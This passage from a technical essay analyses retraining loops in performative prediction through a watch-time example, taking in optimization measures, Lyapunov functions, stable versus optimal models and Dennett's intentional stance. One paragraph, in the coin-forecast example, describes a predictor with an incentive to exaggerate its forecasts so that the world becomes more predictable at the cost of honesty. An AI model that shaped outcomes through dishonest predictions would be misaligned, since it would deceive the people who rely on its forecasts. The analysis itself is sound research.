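The essay rejects this formula because the result depends on outcomes that never happen. It says that adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can make the score as low as we like. The score does depend on such outcomes, but in the loop, adding one with a utility of minus one million raises the score from 5.2 to 6.0 bits, the same as the plain count. The score rises because every real outcome is now about a million units better than the worst, so the differences between them hardly matter.

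The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. Achieving the second best of three outcomes scores zero bits however good that outcome is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total and the other two contribute all of it. Intuitively, the second best should score more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

John Wentworth's approach, which the essay also discusses, converts utilities into probabilities so that raising expected utility is the same as reducing the expected length of the outcome's description. This also gives a number of bits, but one action's advantage over another in bits equals its advantage in units of utility. If the platform counted one unit of utility per second of error instead of one per minute, every difference in bits between two actions would be 60 times as large.

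### Measuring convergence without a ranking

Daniel C, who has worked with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, describes optimization as a fall in entropy, meaning uncertainty about the state of a system. This measure avoids the trouble with ranking because no one has to say which outcome is better. Before the loop runs, the prediction could be any of 64 values, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards it is certain to be 20, so the entropy has fallen by 6 bits. The drop is the same for a loop that settles at 47. However, it measures only how strongly the loop converges, not whether the loop achieves anything.

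Uncertainty can't fall everywhere at once because the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of an isolated system never become the same state. If many starting points lead to the same predicted outcome, a trace of the actual starting point must remain elsewhere. According to Daniel C, the traces may go into the surroundings as waste heat or into the memory of whatever did the work. A system that already has information about its target can use it to reduce the target's disorder without increasing disorder elsewhere.

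Anyone who finds a prediction of 15 for round 2 in the platform's log can calculate that it came from 10 in round 1 and 0 at the start. The stored prediction no longer contains the 6 bits, but the log does. So a measure based on entropy, like Flint's definition, depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If we include the log and the surroundings, no information has been lost.

Daniel C is also dissatisfied that entropy depends on an observer's uncertainty. He prefers to measure a state by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This measure distinguishes well between a gas packed into one corner of a room, which a short program can describe, and a gas spread throughout the room. It is of little use for the loop, because a very short program can describe any whole number below 64, and the choice of programming language may affect the program's length more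 than whether the number is 20 or 47.

Bostock, who writes on the forum LessWrong, has proposed a measure based on derivatives. He picks a part A of a system, a quantity n to disturb and a quantity m to observe later. He makes a tiny change to n and works out how far m moves, once with A free to respond and once with A behaving as it would have without the disturbance. The score is minus the logarithm of the ratio of the first movement to the second. It is positive if A reduces the effect of the disturbance and negative if A increases it.

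The measure gives sensible results for a thermostat. Bostock modelled one that can change a room's temperature by at most p degrees per unit of time, and added up how much it reduced disturbances over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. After 10 units of time, halving the thermostat's heating and cooling power from p = 1 to p = 0.5 halved its total score from 19.96 to 9.98.

He also tried the Lorenz system, a set of three linked equations that is famous for its chaotic behaviour:

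dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz

With σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 0.8, x, y and z all approach zero from any start. Yet when Bostock took x as the part A and disturbed y, the score was negative, because x slows y's return to zero. In a calculation near zero, only 0.7% of a small disturbance to y remains after 5 units of time if x stays at zero. If x can respond, it rises with y, and 37% of the disturbance remains. The ratio is about 54, which gives a score of about −4 in natural logarithms.

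This is the only measure so far on which a converging process can score below zero, but it has problems. With ρ = 28, the Lorenz system is chaotic, and Bostock's scores fluctuated wildly and tended to become negative. In another test, the two movements had opposite signs for a while, so their ratio was negative and had no real logarithm.

Bostock's measure distinguishes between two things that the watch-time loop might be optimizing. With the prediction as A, the test is to raise the unaided watch time from 10 to 12 minutes. If the prediction stays at 20, visitors watch for 22 minutes, 2 more than before. If the platform keeps retraining, they eventually watch for 24 minutes, 4 more than before. The second increase is twice the first, so the score is −1 bit, which means that the prediction makes watch time more sensitive to video quality.

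The score is very different if we observe the gap between the prediction and the actual watch time instead. A prediction that stays at 20 leaves a gap of 2 minutes. Each round of retraining halves this gap, so the score is 1 bit after one round, 2 bits after two, and so on. By this measure, retraining optimizes the accuracy of the prediction but works against a steady watch time.

### Every loop that settles goes downhill

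We can often explain why a physical system converges by finding a quantity that it reduces. A ball in a valley loses energy to friction until it reaches the bottom. In the watch-time loop, the natural candidate is (f − 20)², the squared distance from the fixed point. In the run that starts at 0, it falls from 400 to 100, 25 and then 6.25. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function if it falls along every path until the system reaches its attractor.

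A Lyapunov function is useful because it can prove that a system converges without anyone having to calculate its paths. *Lorenz systems* gives a standard version of the theorem. Suppose that a quantity is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, falls along every path, and grows without limit far from the resting point. Then every path leads to that point. For the Lorenz system with ρ below 1, the quantity x²/σ + y² + z² meets all these conditions. When ρ is 0.8, its rate of change is

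−2(x − 0.9y)² − 0.38y² − 2βz²

which is negative everywhere except at zero. So the system in which Bostock found a negative score nevertheless goes steadily downhill.

We can write the watch-time loop as gradient descent, the method Flint's program used to find the square root of 2. The slope of (f − 20)² is 2(f − 20), and subtracting 0.25 times this slope from f gives 10 + 0.5f, which is the loop's update rule. This might suggest that the loop is an optimizer with (f − 20)² as its objective.

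However, we could say something similar about any system that converges in an orderly way. Converse Lyapunov theorems start from convergence and prove that a Lyapunov function exists. They require the resting point to be asymptotically stable, the usual term for a single point that is attracting in Milnor's sense. They also require the rule to be reasonably well behaved. For a continuous-time system, it is enough that small changes in the state change its rate of change at most proportionally.

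For a loop that runs in separate rounds, one way to build such a function is to add up the squared distances from the fixed point, from the current round onward. Starting from 0, the watch-time loop gives 400 + 100 + 25 + 6.25 + ..., which totals 533.3. After one round, the 400 drops out, leaving 133.3. The sum always falls because each round removes a positive number.

We can construct a score that falls every round by adding the squared distances from the fixed point over the current and all later rounds. This works for any loop whose squared distances shrink fast enough to have a finite total, even if the loop sometimes moves away from its fixed point before it returns. (The general proofs adjust the terms to keep the total finite when convergence is slow.) For the rule x²(3 − 2x), a start at 0.4 gives a sum of 0.41, which falls to 0.25, 0.13 and 0.05 over the next three rounds. The platform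 in that example therefore steadily improves on an objective, even though it is drifting toward a video that nobody clicks on.

The conditions do exclude some systems, such as Flint's satellite, which has no attractor. They also exclude Milnor's rule on the circle, where some points that start near zero go the long way round to reach it. A continuous quantity that is lowest at zero can't fall throughout that trip, because it must be small near zero and larger on the far side of the circle. But these systems fail because they don't converge in the required way, and for systems that do, the existence of a Lyapunov function adds no further test.

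Requiring a process to follow the steepest way down, as gradient descent does, is mostly no stricter than requiring it to go down at all. In 2012, Tomáš Bárta, Ralph Chill and Eva Fašangová proved that every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system away from its resting points, provided that we choose a suitable way of measuring distance. The choice matters because the steepest direction is the one in which a function falls most per unit of distance.

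For example, the equations dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y describe a point that spirals into the origin. The quantity x² + y² falls along the spiral, but with ordinary distances the steepest way down is a straight line to the origin. We can stretch distances in some directions and shrink them in others, by amounts that vary from place to place, so that the spiral becomes the steepest way down.

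Saying that a loop "descends something" therefore adds nothing to saying that it converges. The function isn't unique, since |f − 20| and (f − 20)⁴ decrease along the same paths as (f − 20)². It would be more informative to find that the loop reduces a quantity, such as its performative risk, that someone had reason to care about before seeing where the loop went.

### Can stricter rules save the measure?

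*The ground of optimization* requires recovery from disturbances, which can exclude trivial cases. The settings file fails this test because it does not restore the 47 if someone changes it. The loop passes. If someone overwrites its prediction with random values a hundred times, it returns to 20 every time, and each return scores 6 bits compared with leaving the new value in place. But every system covered by the converse theorems also passes, for the same reason Kosoy called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant.

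Fixing the ranking in advance works better. The next table uses four rankings that somebody could have written down before the loop ran. It shows the scores for the original video, where the loop settles at 20, and for the better video, where it settles at 47.

| Ranking | Bits when the loop settles at 20 | Bits when the loop settles at 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to 20 minutes | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Closest to 47 minutes | 0.5 | 6.0 |
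| Longest watch time | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Smallest gap between prediction and watch time | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Only the last ranking gives a high score for both videos. An engineer could have chosen it without knowing anything about either video, because it ranks outcomes by what the fitting code is meant to achieve. The ranking by closeness to 20 gives a high score only when the video happens to suit it. A high score for both videos is better evidence about what the loop optimizes than any score for a single outcome.

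A process can score well on a ranking fixed in advance even when we would hesitate to call it an optimizer. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* gives the example of a gas that spreads through a container. If a physicist ranks the gas's states by disorder before removing a partition, the gas moves up the ranking as expected. Yudkowsky's measure handles this case better than a ranking alone. Nearly all arrangements of the molecules are about as disordered as the final one, so the gas scores hardly any bits.

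Yudkowsky answers the coin problem by requiring a compact description. If someone tells us what a mind wants and how powerful it is, this information should shorten our description of what happens by more than its own length. Naming the sequence that a mind supposedly wanted from 30 coin flips takes about 30 bits, which is all we could save by knowing it. Likewise, naming 20 as the target out of 64 possibilities takes 6 bits and saves 6. For a thousand videos with different fixed points, naming a target for each would take 6,000 bits and save the same number. The single statement that predictions end up equal to watch times saves much more than its own length, because anyone who knows how visitors respond to predictions can use it to work out where the loop will settle for every video.

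He adds that there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can just say so, and saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. The watch-time loop does not clearly meet this requirement. The sentence "each week, the new prediction is last week's mean watch time" is about as short as any statement of a goal, and it also predicts the intermediate rounds.

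Yudkowsky thinks it is useful to describe a system as an optimizer when we can disturb it and still predict its final outcome, but can't predict its steps in detail. An outsider who sees only a noisy series of predictions could be in that position, but the engineer who wrote the code would not. Yudkowsky accepts that the test depends on the observer, and notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe even humans as optimizers. Later tests of compactness compare a system with explicit models of agents, but they also assume that a description should include a goal only if the goal is useful.

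The remaining option is to fix both the ranking and the default in advance. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests choosing a reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and measuring how much better or worse other agents do in the same environment. If the concern is that the platform makes people watch for too long, we can rank outcomes by watch time, from 0 to 63 minutes, and compare the loop with a platform whose predictions don't influence visitors. Without that influence, visitors watch for 10 minutes, which scores 0.25 bits. With it, they watch for 20 minutes, which scores 0.54 bits, so the loop contributes about 0.3 bits.

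This number is small, but it doesn't depend on choosing the target after seeing the result. It can also serve as evidence, as the critic of Yudkowsky's essay wanted. A system that chose its predictions to keep people watching could always predict 63 minutes, and visitors would then watch for 41.5 minutes, which scores 1.5 bits. An outcome of 20 minutes is therefore evidence that the platform doesn't contain such a system.

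## What does a retraining loop converge to, and does it minimize anything?

When a retraining loop converges, it converges to a performatively stable model. We learn little from the fact that such a loop has a Lyapunov function, so it is more useful to ask whether the loop also reduces performative risk.

### Performative risk and decoupled risk

Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear while a model θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be that model's loss on a data point z. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction to machine learning, define performative risk as

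PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ)

The model has two roles here, since it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. Decoupled risk separates these roles by scoring one model, φ, on the data that another model, θ, produces:

DR(φ, θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; φ) when z comes from D(θ)

So PR(θ) = DR(θ, θ). A model θ is performatively stable if no φ makes DR(φ, θ) lower than PR(θ), and performatively optimal if no φ makes DR(φ, φ) lower than PR(θ).

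In the watch-time loop, suppose the platform scores a prediction a on the watch times that appear while it uses the prediction f. With squared error, the decoupled risk is

DR(a, f) = (a − 10 − 0.5f)² + v(f)

The first term is the squared bias, the squared gap between the prediction and the mean watch time. The second, v(f), is the variance of watch times. If a = f, the sum of the two terms is the performative risk, (0.5f − 10)² + v(f).

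Each week, the platform has data for only one value of f. It can use those data to calculate the error of any a, but not what would have happened under a different f. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, this makes an optimal model much harder to recognize than a stable one. A company can check that a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and refitting, but to check that it is optimal, the company would need to know how well each alternative would do on the data that alternative would produce.

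### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data are not too sensitive to the model. They measure sensitivity with a number ε, such that two models a distance d apart produce data distributions at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance we would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

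The theorem also requires the loss to have a curvature of at least γ, meaning that its slope changes by at least γ for each unit of change in the model. This property, called strong convexity, gives the loss a single lowest point. The slope must also change by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data. (L is written as β in the original paper, but here β is the strength of feedback.) If ε < γ/L, retraining converges from any starting model to the only stable one.

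To see why, suppose two companies deploy models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most Lεd at any given model. Each company then retrains to the model where its own slope is zero. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two new models are at most Lεd/γ apart. If Lε/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most Lε/γ. This makes retraining a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point.

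For the squared error (a − y)², both γ and L are 2. If raising the prediction by a minute lengthens every visit by half a minute, ε is 0.5. By the theorem, the distance to the fixed point then shrinks by at least half in every round, and here it shrinks by exactly half. If the first prediction is 0, the theorem guarantees a prediction within 0.1 minutes of 20 after 11 rounds, but the loop gets that close after 8.

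Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the result of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. The older result shows that a self-fulfilling prediction exists, while the theorem also gives a procedure for reaching a stable model. The model doesn't have to be able to predict perfectly.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any one of the assumptions allows loops that never settle. For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is always εθ, and the loss is yθ, which has no curvature. The best θ is −1 whenever y is positive and 1 whenever y is negative, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

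### The best prediction can be somewhere else

The variance v(f) doesn't affect where the watch-time loop settles, because it doesn't depend on a and so doesn't change which a fits best. But it can change which prediction has the lowest performative risk. The table follows the run that starts at 0 under three variance rules. All three rules are made up for illustration, and the last applies only to predictions between 0 and 40.

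| Round | Prediction f | Risk if variance is 20 | Risk if variance is f | Risk if variance is 500 − (f − 20)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 425 |
| 2 | 15 | 26.25 | 21.25 | 481.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 21.56 | 19.06 | 495.31 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 20.39 | 19.14 | 498.83 |
| 5 | 19.375 | 20.10 | 19.47 | 499.71 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 20 | 500 |

If the variance is always 20, the performative risk falls in every round and the stable prediction is also the optimal one. Retraining therefore minimizes performative risk here, but we can't conclude from this case alone that it always does.

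If the variance equals f, perhaps because a more prominent video attracts a more mixed audience, the lowest risk is 19, at a prediction of 18. The loop passes that point and its risk goes back up. At 18, visitors would watch for 19 minutes on average, so the squared bias would be 1, compared with 0 at a prediction of 20, but the variance would be 18 instead of 20. If someone set the prediction to 18, retraining would move it to 19, then 19.5, and on toward 20.

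If the variance is 500 − (f − 20)², watch times are hardest to predict when the prediction f is 20. The performative risk is then 500 − 0.75(f − 20)², so the loop moves steadily toward the prediction with the highest risk. The risk is 500 at the stable prediction of 20, compared with 425 at 10 and 200 at either 0 or 40.

Yet in every round, the fitting code lowers the error on the existing data. In the first round, changing the prediction from 0 to 10 lowers the error from 200 to 100. Deploying the new prediction changes the data, and the error rises to 425. The next fit lowers it to 400, and the next deployment raises it to 481.25. Each deployment adds more error than the previous fit removed.

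Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, draw this as a path across a landscape, with the model that makes predictions on one axis and the model that shapes the data on the other. Fitting moves the point along the first axis only, and deployment then moves it along the second until the two models are the same again. In one example, a company takes one gradient descent step between deployments. Its model passes the optimal point and continues to a stable point with higher risk, much as the watch-time loop does when the variance equals f.

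Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same mechanism. A coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to 1 or −1, and the forecaster announces 1/2 + θX as the probability of heads. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and X is 1, the stable forecast is 62.5%, which is correct. The optimal forecast is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads 63.3% of the time.

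Exaggerating lowers performative risk because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A forecaster trying to minimize performative risk would have a reason to make the world more predictable, even if that meant being less honest. Retraining removes the exaggeration because it treats the current data as fixed. So failing to minimize performative risk isn't always a defect, which matters for predictors that anticipate their own effects.

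### How bad can a stable model be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Kε/γ apart, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. This is reassuring only if K is small. If watch times and predictions range from 0 to 60 minutes, K is 120 for squared error. With ε at 0.5 and γ at 2, the bound is 60 minutes, which holds for any two predictions in that range.

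Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that no better general guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For any curvature γ and gap Δ, they construct a problem whose loss has curvature γ but whose only stable model has the highest performative risk, at least Δ above the lowest.

In this construction, every data point is εθ and the loss is −Lθz + (γ/2)θ², so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εL)θ². Suppose L and γ are both 1, ε is 0.75, and θ can range from −1 to 1. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.5625, and on toward 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so retraining raises it from −0.25 toward its maximum of 0. If θ could range from −100 to 100, the gap in performative risk between the stable model and the best one would be 2,500.

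The same thing happens for any ε between γ/2L and γ/L. The convergence theorem applies below γ/L, and above γ/2L the point the loop converges to is the worst one. Miller and colleagues describe the performative risk in this example as strongly convex, but this must be a slip, because the loss is strongly convex in θ while the performative risk curves downward.

They also prove that the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/2L and the data from a model halfway between two others are no harder to predict than an equal mixture of the data from those two, and similarly for other proportions. Convexity makes the optimum easier to search for, but retraining may still not find it. For example, when the variance of watch times equals f, the performative risk is convex, yet retraining ends 2 minutes away from the minimum. Miller and colleagues propose that a company first estimate how the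 data respond to its models, and then choose a model with that response in mind.

### Strong feedback and the stable signal

If each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of watching, the data respond too strongly to the predictions for the convergence theorem to apply, and the watch-time predictions grow without limit. Hardt proved in 2026 that a suitable penalty on large predictions can still make such a loop converge in a direction determined by the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model.

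He assumes that the mean outcome is αf* + βf, where α is positive and both α and β are the same for every video. He also assumes that the platform has enough data to know each video's mean outcome exactly and can give each video its own prediction. Deployment may change how often visitors see each video, as long as no video disappears from the data.

When β is 1.2 and the penalty δ is 0.5, the update rule is (10 + 1.2f)/1.5. Starting from 20, the prediction rises to 22.7, 24.8 and 26.5, and eventually settles at 33.3.

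The penalized loop converges to an inaccurate prediction. Visitors watch for 50 minutes when the platform predicts 33.3, so it underestimates watch time by 16.7 minutes every week and never corrects the error. The prediction of 33.3 is also not performatively stable for the original squared error, because the only fixed point without the penalty is −50, which is impossible as a watch time. If the variance is constant, the penalized loop doesn't minimize performative risk either, since the squared bias is about 278 at 33.3 but only 100 at a prediction of zero.

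The loop recovers the relative size of the stable signal across videos, which Hardt calls its direction. Suppose visitors would watch three videos for 5, 10 and 20 minutes without any help. The penalized predictions settle at 16.7, 33.3 and 66.7, which are in the same proportions, even if the first model ranked the videos in the opposite order. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, but repeated retraining still eventually ranks items by quality. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, each round removes only 10% of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the original error.

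The ranking can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some videos than for others. For example, a video with an unaided watch time of 10 minutes and a β of 0.5 settles at 20 minutes. A better video, with an unaided time of 12 minutes and a β of 0.2, settles at 15. Hardt's convergence proof covers such cases, but he notes that the limit may no longer point in the same direction as the stable signal.

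A platform that only needs a ranking can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that this works for any positive β unless the first model points exactly opposite the signal.

If the feedback is constant and there is no noise, you can calculate the stable point from three consecutive predictions without waiting for convergence. In the run that goes from 0 to 10 and then 15, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The method also works on a diverging run, although the answer may be useless, as with −50.

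Hardt applies similar mathematics to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of the data in each round is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the difference between the model and the real distribution shrinks by 10% a round. With no real data, an idealized model trained on unlimited generated text doesn't change. If developers keep all the old data and add equal amounts of real and generated text in each round, the difference shrinks much more slowly and is roughly proportional to 1/√t after t rounds. In both cases that include real data, retraining does approach the lowest possible error on real text, because Hardt assumes that the real text isn't affected by the model.

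### Stability from past data

Plain retraining uses only the latest data, but including older data can help it converge. Suppose visitors would watch a video for 22 minutes if the platform predicted zero, but each predicted minute reduces watching by 1.2 minutes. With plain retraining, predictions that start at 9 swing to 11.2, 8.6, 11.7 and 7.9, and the swings keep growing. If the platform fits each prediction to the last two rounds of data from the second update on, the predictions go from 9 to 11.2, 9.9, 9.4, 10.5 and 10.1, and settle at 10. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that methods that reuse data from earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems than plain retraining, and can converge faster.

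Some loops have no stable model to converge to. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction θ is between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining therefore alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1. Sudden changes in outcome like the one at 1/2 are common when institutions act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence that a pupil's chance of graduating in Wisconsin jumps at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help.

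If the forecaster in the cutoff example starts at 0 and fits each prediction to all past outcomes, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they converge to 1/2. None of these predictions is stable. But half of them are 1/2, which produces an outcome of 0, and nearly all the others are slightly lower, which produces an outcome of 1. The outcomes are therefore about half zeros and half ones, and the best single prediction for such data is 1/2.

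*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a general version of this. It uses regret, which is the total loss of the models a company has used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. If the company then picks one of its T past models at random for each prediction, in expectation no single model could beat this mixture on the data the mixture produces by more than the regret divided by T.

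The proof relies on each round's data coming from the model in use at the time. The company's recorded losses are therefore, apart from sampling error, the mixture's losses on its own data. We can score any rival model on the same data, and the regret limits how much better the rival can do. For strongly convex losses with bounded slopes, refitting on all past data keeps the regret below a constant times log(T) + 1, so the mixture gets closer to stability as T grows.

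The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions. It also avoids the computational difficulty of finding a single stable model when ε is above γ/L. That problem is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

However, regret measures the rivals' loss on data that the company's own models produced, not on the data the rivals would produce. It therefore concerns decoupled risk, and low regret doesn't imply low performative risk. Suppose again that each predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of watching, but the platform's software caps predictions at 60. Plain retraining takes the prediction from 20 to 60 in three rounds, and only the cap keeps it there, since visitors then watch for 82 minutes. Refitting on all past data also reaches 60, but much more slowly. With constant variance, 60 has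 the highest performative risk of any allowed prediction.

### Where a loop starts can decide where it ends

Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, studied loops with several stable models. Their "region of attraction" means a basin of attraction. They found conditions under which a loop that starts close enough to a local minimum of performative risk will move to a small area around it and stay there. They say these conditions may be hard to check in practice.

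In the click-share example, retraining can look like minimization within each basin. If a share x²(3 − 2x) of visitors click when the platform predicts x, the performative risk for squared error is 4x²(1 − x)². This risk is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 1/2, the border between the two basins. Retraining lowers the risk from every starting point except 0, 1/2 and 1, where the prediction doesn't change.

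This depends on the symmetry of the curve. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the outcome has probability exp(1 − 1/(1 − (x − 1)²)) when the prediction x is between 0 and 1. The predictions 0 and 1 are again stable and have zero risk. But numerically, the border between their basins is at about 0.23, while the performative risk peaks at about 0.40. Starting from 0.3, moving downhill on the performative risk leads to 0, while retraining leads to 1. The first round of retraining moves the prediction to 0.38 and raises the risk from 0.243 to 0.273, and the risk eventually falls to zero in later rounds.

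Two outcomes can also have the same performative risk even though people would judge them very differently. *Which Echo Chamber?*, an earlier version of the work by Dong and Ratliff, simulates a company that hires people with a classifier and retrains it on their productivity. Applicants come from two groups, and their productivity doesn't depend on which group they belong to. If one of the groups makes up less than 30% of hires, fewer of its members apply in the next round, and if it makes up more than 30%, more of them apply, up to half of all applicants.

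Dong and Ratliff started two runs with different classifiers, with that group making up 30% of applicants in both. After 300 rounds, both classifiers ignored group membership. The group's members were still applying in the run that started with a classifier favourable to them, but had largely stopped in the other. A classifier that ignores group membership makes the same errors in both cases, so performative risk gives no reason to prefer either outcome. The simulation uses an invented response rule, so it isn't evidence about real employers.

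### When does retraining reduce performative risk?

Dong and colleagues split the slope of the performative risk into two parts: the effect of changing the predictions while the data stay fixed, and the effect of changing the data while the predictions stay fixed. Retraining in small steps follows only the first part. They call a loop performatively aligned if the second part never raises the risk as the loop moves. With a single number to predict, this means the second part must be zero, or must have the opposite sign to the first and be no larger. The performative risk is then a Lyapunov function near its minimum.

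For the watch-time loop, the first part is f − 20, and the second is −0.5(f − 20) plus the slope of the variance. If the variance is constant, the second part has the opposite sign and is half as large, so the loop is aligned. If the variance equals f, alignment fails between 18 and 22, and the risk rises as the loop moves from 18 to 20. If the variance is 500 − (f − 20)², the second part is −2.5(f − 20), which outweighs the first everywhere except at 20.

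With more than one prediction, retraining may not follow the ordinary slope of any function. Suppose a platform predicts watch time for a film and its trailer. Raising the trailer's prediction by a minute adds half a minute to the time people spend watching the film, but raising the film's prediction by a minute takes half a minute from the trailer, because people go straight to the film. For retraining to follow the slope of a function, these two effects would have to be equal, but they have opposite signs. The loop still converges, halving its distance from the fixed point in each round while turning through a right angle around it.

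Each round of retraining minimizes error on the data it receives, but the sequence of rounds minimizes performative risk only in special cases. For example, a converging loop with squared error and a flexible model minimizes performative risk if predictions change the average outcome but not the spread around it.

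## Does it help to describe the loop as having a goal?

Even if a retraining loop doesn't minimize anything of interest, it might be easier to predict if we treat it as having a goal. We treat other people this way without knowing what happens in their brains. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them, and that there is nothing more to having them. This standard doesn't require a goal to be stored anywhere in the system, so a loop could in principle meet it.

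### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system's behavior, which he calls stances. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner for too long.

When we take the design stance, we assume that a system will do what its designers built it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, we can no longer predict its behavior from its design and have to use physics instead.

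Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This rarely gives exact predictions, but it can rule out a lot. In a typical chess position, for example, it can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

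Dennett applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which he admits is an extreme case. The thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. If the thermostat could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to use for anything except heating, and it would be more natural to say that it has beliefs about the room. Dennett sees no point at which a system suddenly begins to have real beliefs.

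It seems that anything can be described as a rational agent. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is in the best place to be and wants to stay there. Dennett doesn't count the lectern as having beliefs and desires, because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. We already knew that it would stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

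The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the opposite worry. If Martians could predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the paths of particles, they wouldn't need the intentional stance, so would people have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view? Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing "a real pattern". A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians could predict each version separately without noticing what they have in common. Dennett returned to the subject in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*.

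### What a goal would add to the update rule

Under the design stance, we can predict every round of the watch-time loop from its update rule alone. If we instead said that the loop wants visitors to watch for 20 minutes, we could predict only where it stops, and, as with the lectern, we would be choosing that desire to fit a result we already know.

A desire for accurate predictions is a better candidate, because we could propose it before seeing where the loop goes. But we would also have to attribute beliefs to the loop, and Dennett's rule is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's desires and that its experience has made available. In the run that starts at 0, the log soon records that a prediction of 0 led to 10 minutes of watching and a prediction of 10 led to 15. An agent that wanted accuracy could see from this that its predictions affect watch time. If it assumed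 a straight-line relationship, it would predict 20 next, but the loop predicts 15.

We can repair the account by also giving the loop a belief that visitors ignore the predictions. But this belief is false in nearly every logged round, and Dennett says that a false belief needs a special story about how it arose. With the extra belief, the intentional stance gives the right numbers only because it restates the update rule.

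*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" for judging such cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different things it senses, and one physiological explanation is unlikely to cover them all. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unites facts that would otherwise look unrelated. The loop's behaviour doesn't have this variety. The prediction rises from 0, falls from 60 and returns to 20 after someone overwrites it, all for the same mechanical reason.

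Someone who looked at only one version of the code could still miss a pattern. The platform could calculate the mean directly, approach it in small steps or pay a clerk to work it out in a spreadsheet, and the prediction would settle at 20 in each case. But the design stance already describes this pattern, because in every version the system fits its predictions to watch times, as its designers built it to do.

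### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that gives the probability of each output, based on earlier inputs and outputs. It describes an agent by a goal, and assumes that the agent usually takes the best action for that goal.

Let x be the inputs to a system and y its outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over many possible devices, with a weight for each, and M_g(y | x) is the same for agents. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, then by Bayes' rule

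P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had the goal of reaching one balloon. Each possible device's next move depended only on its last move and what was in the cell in front of it.

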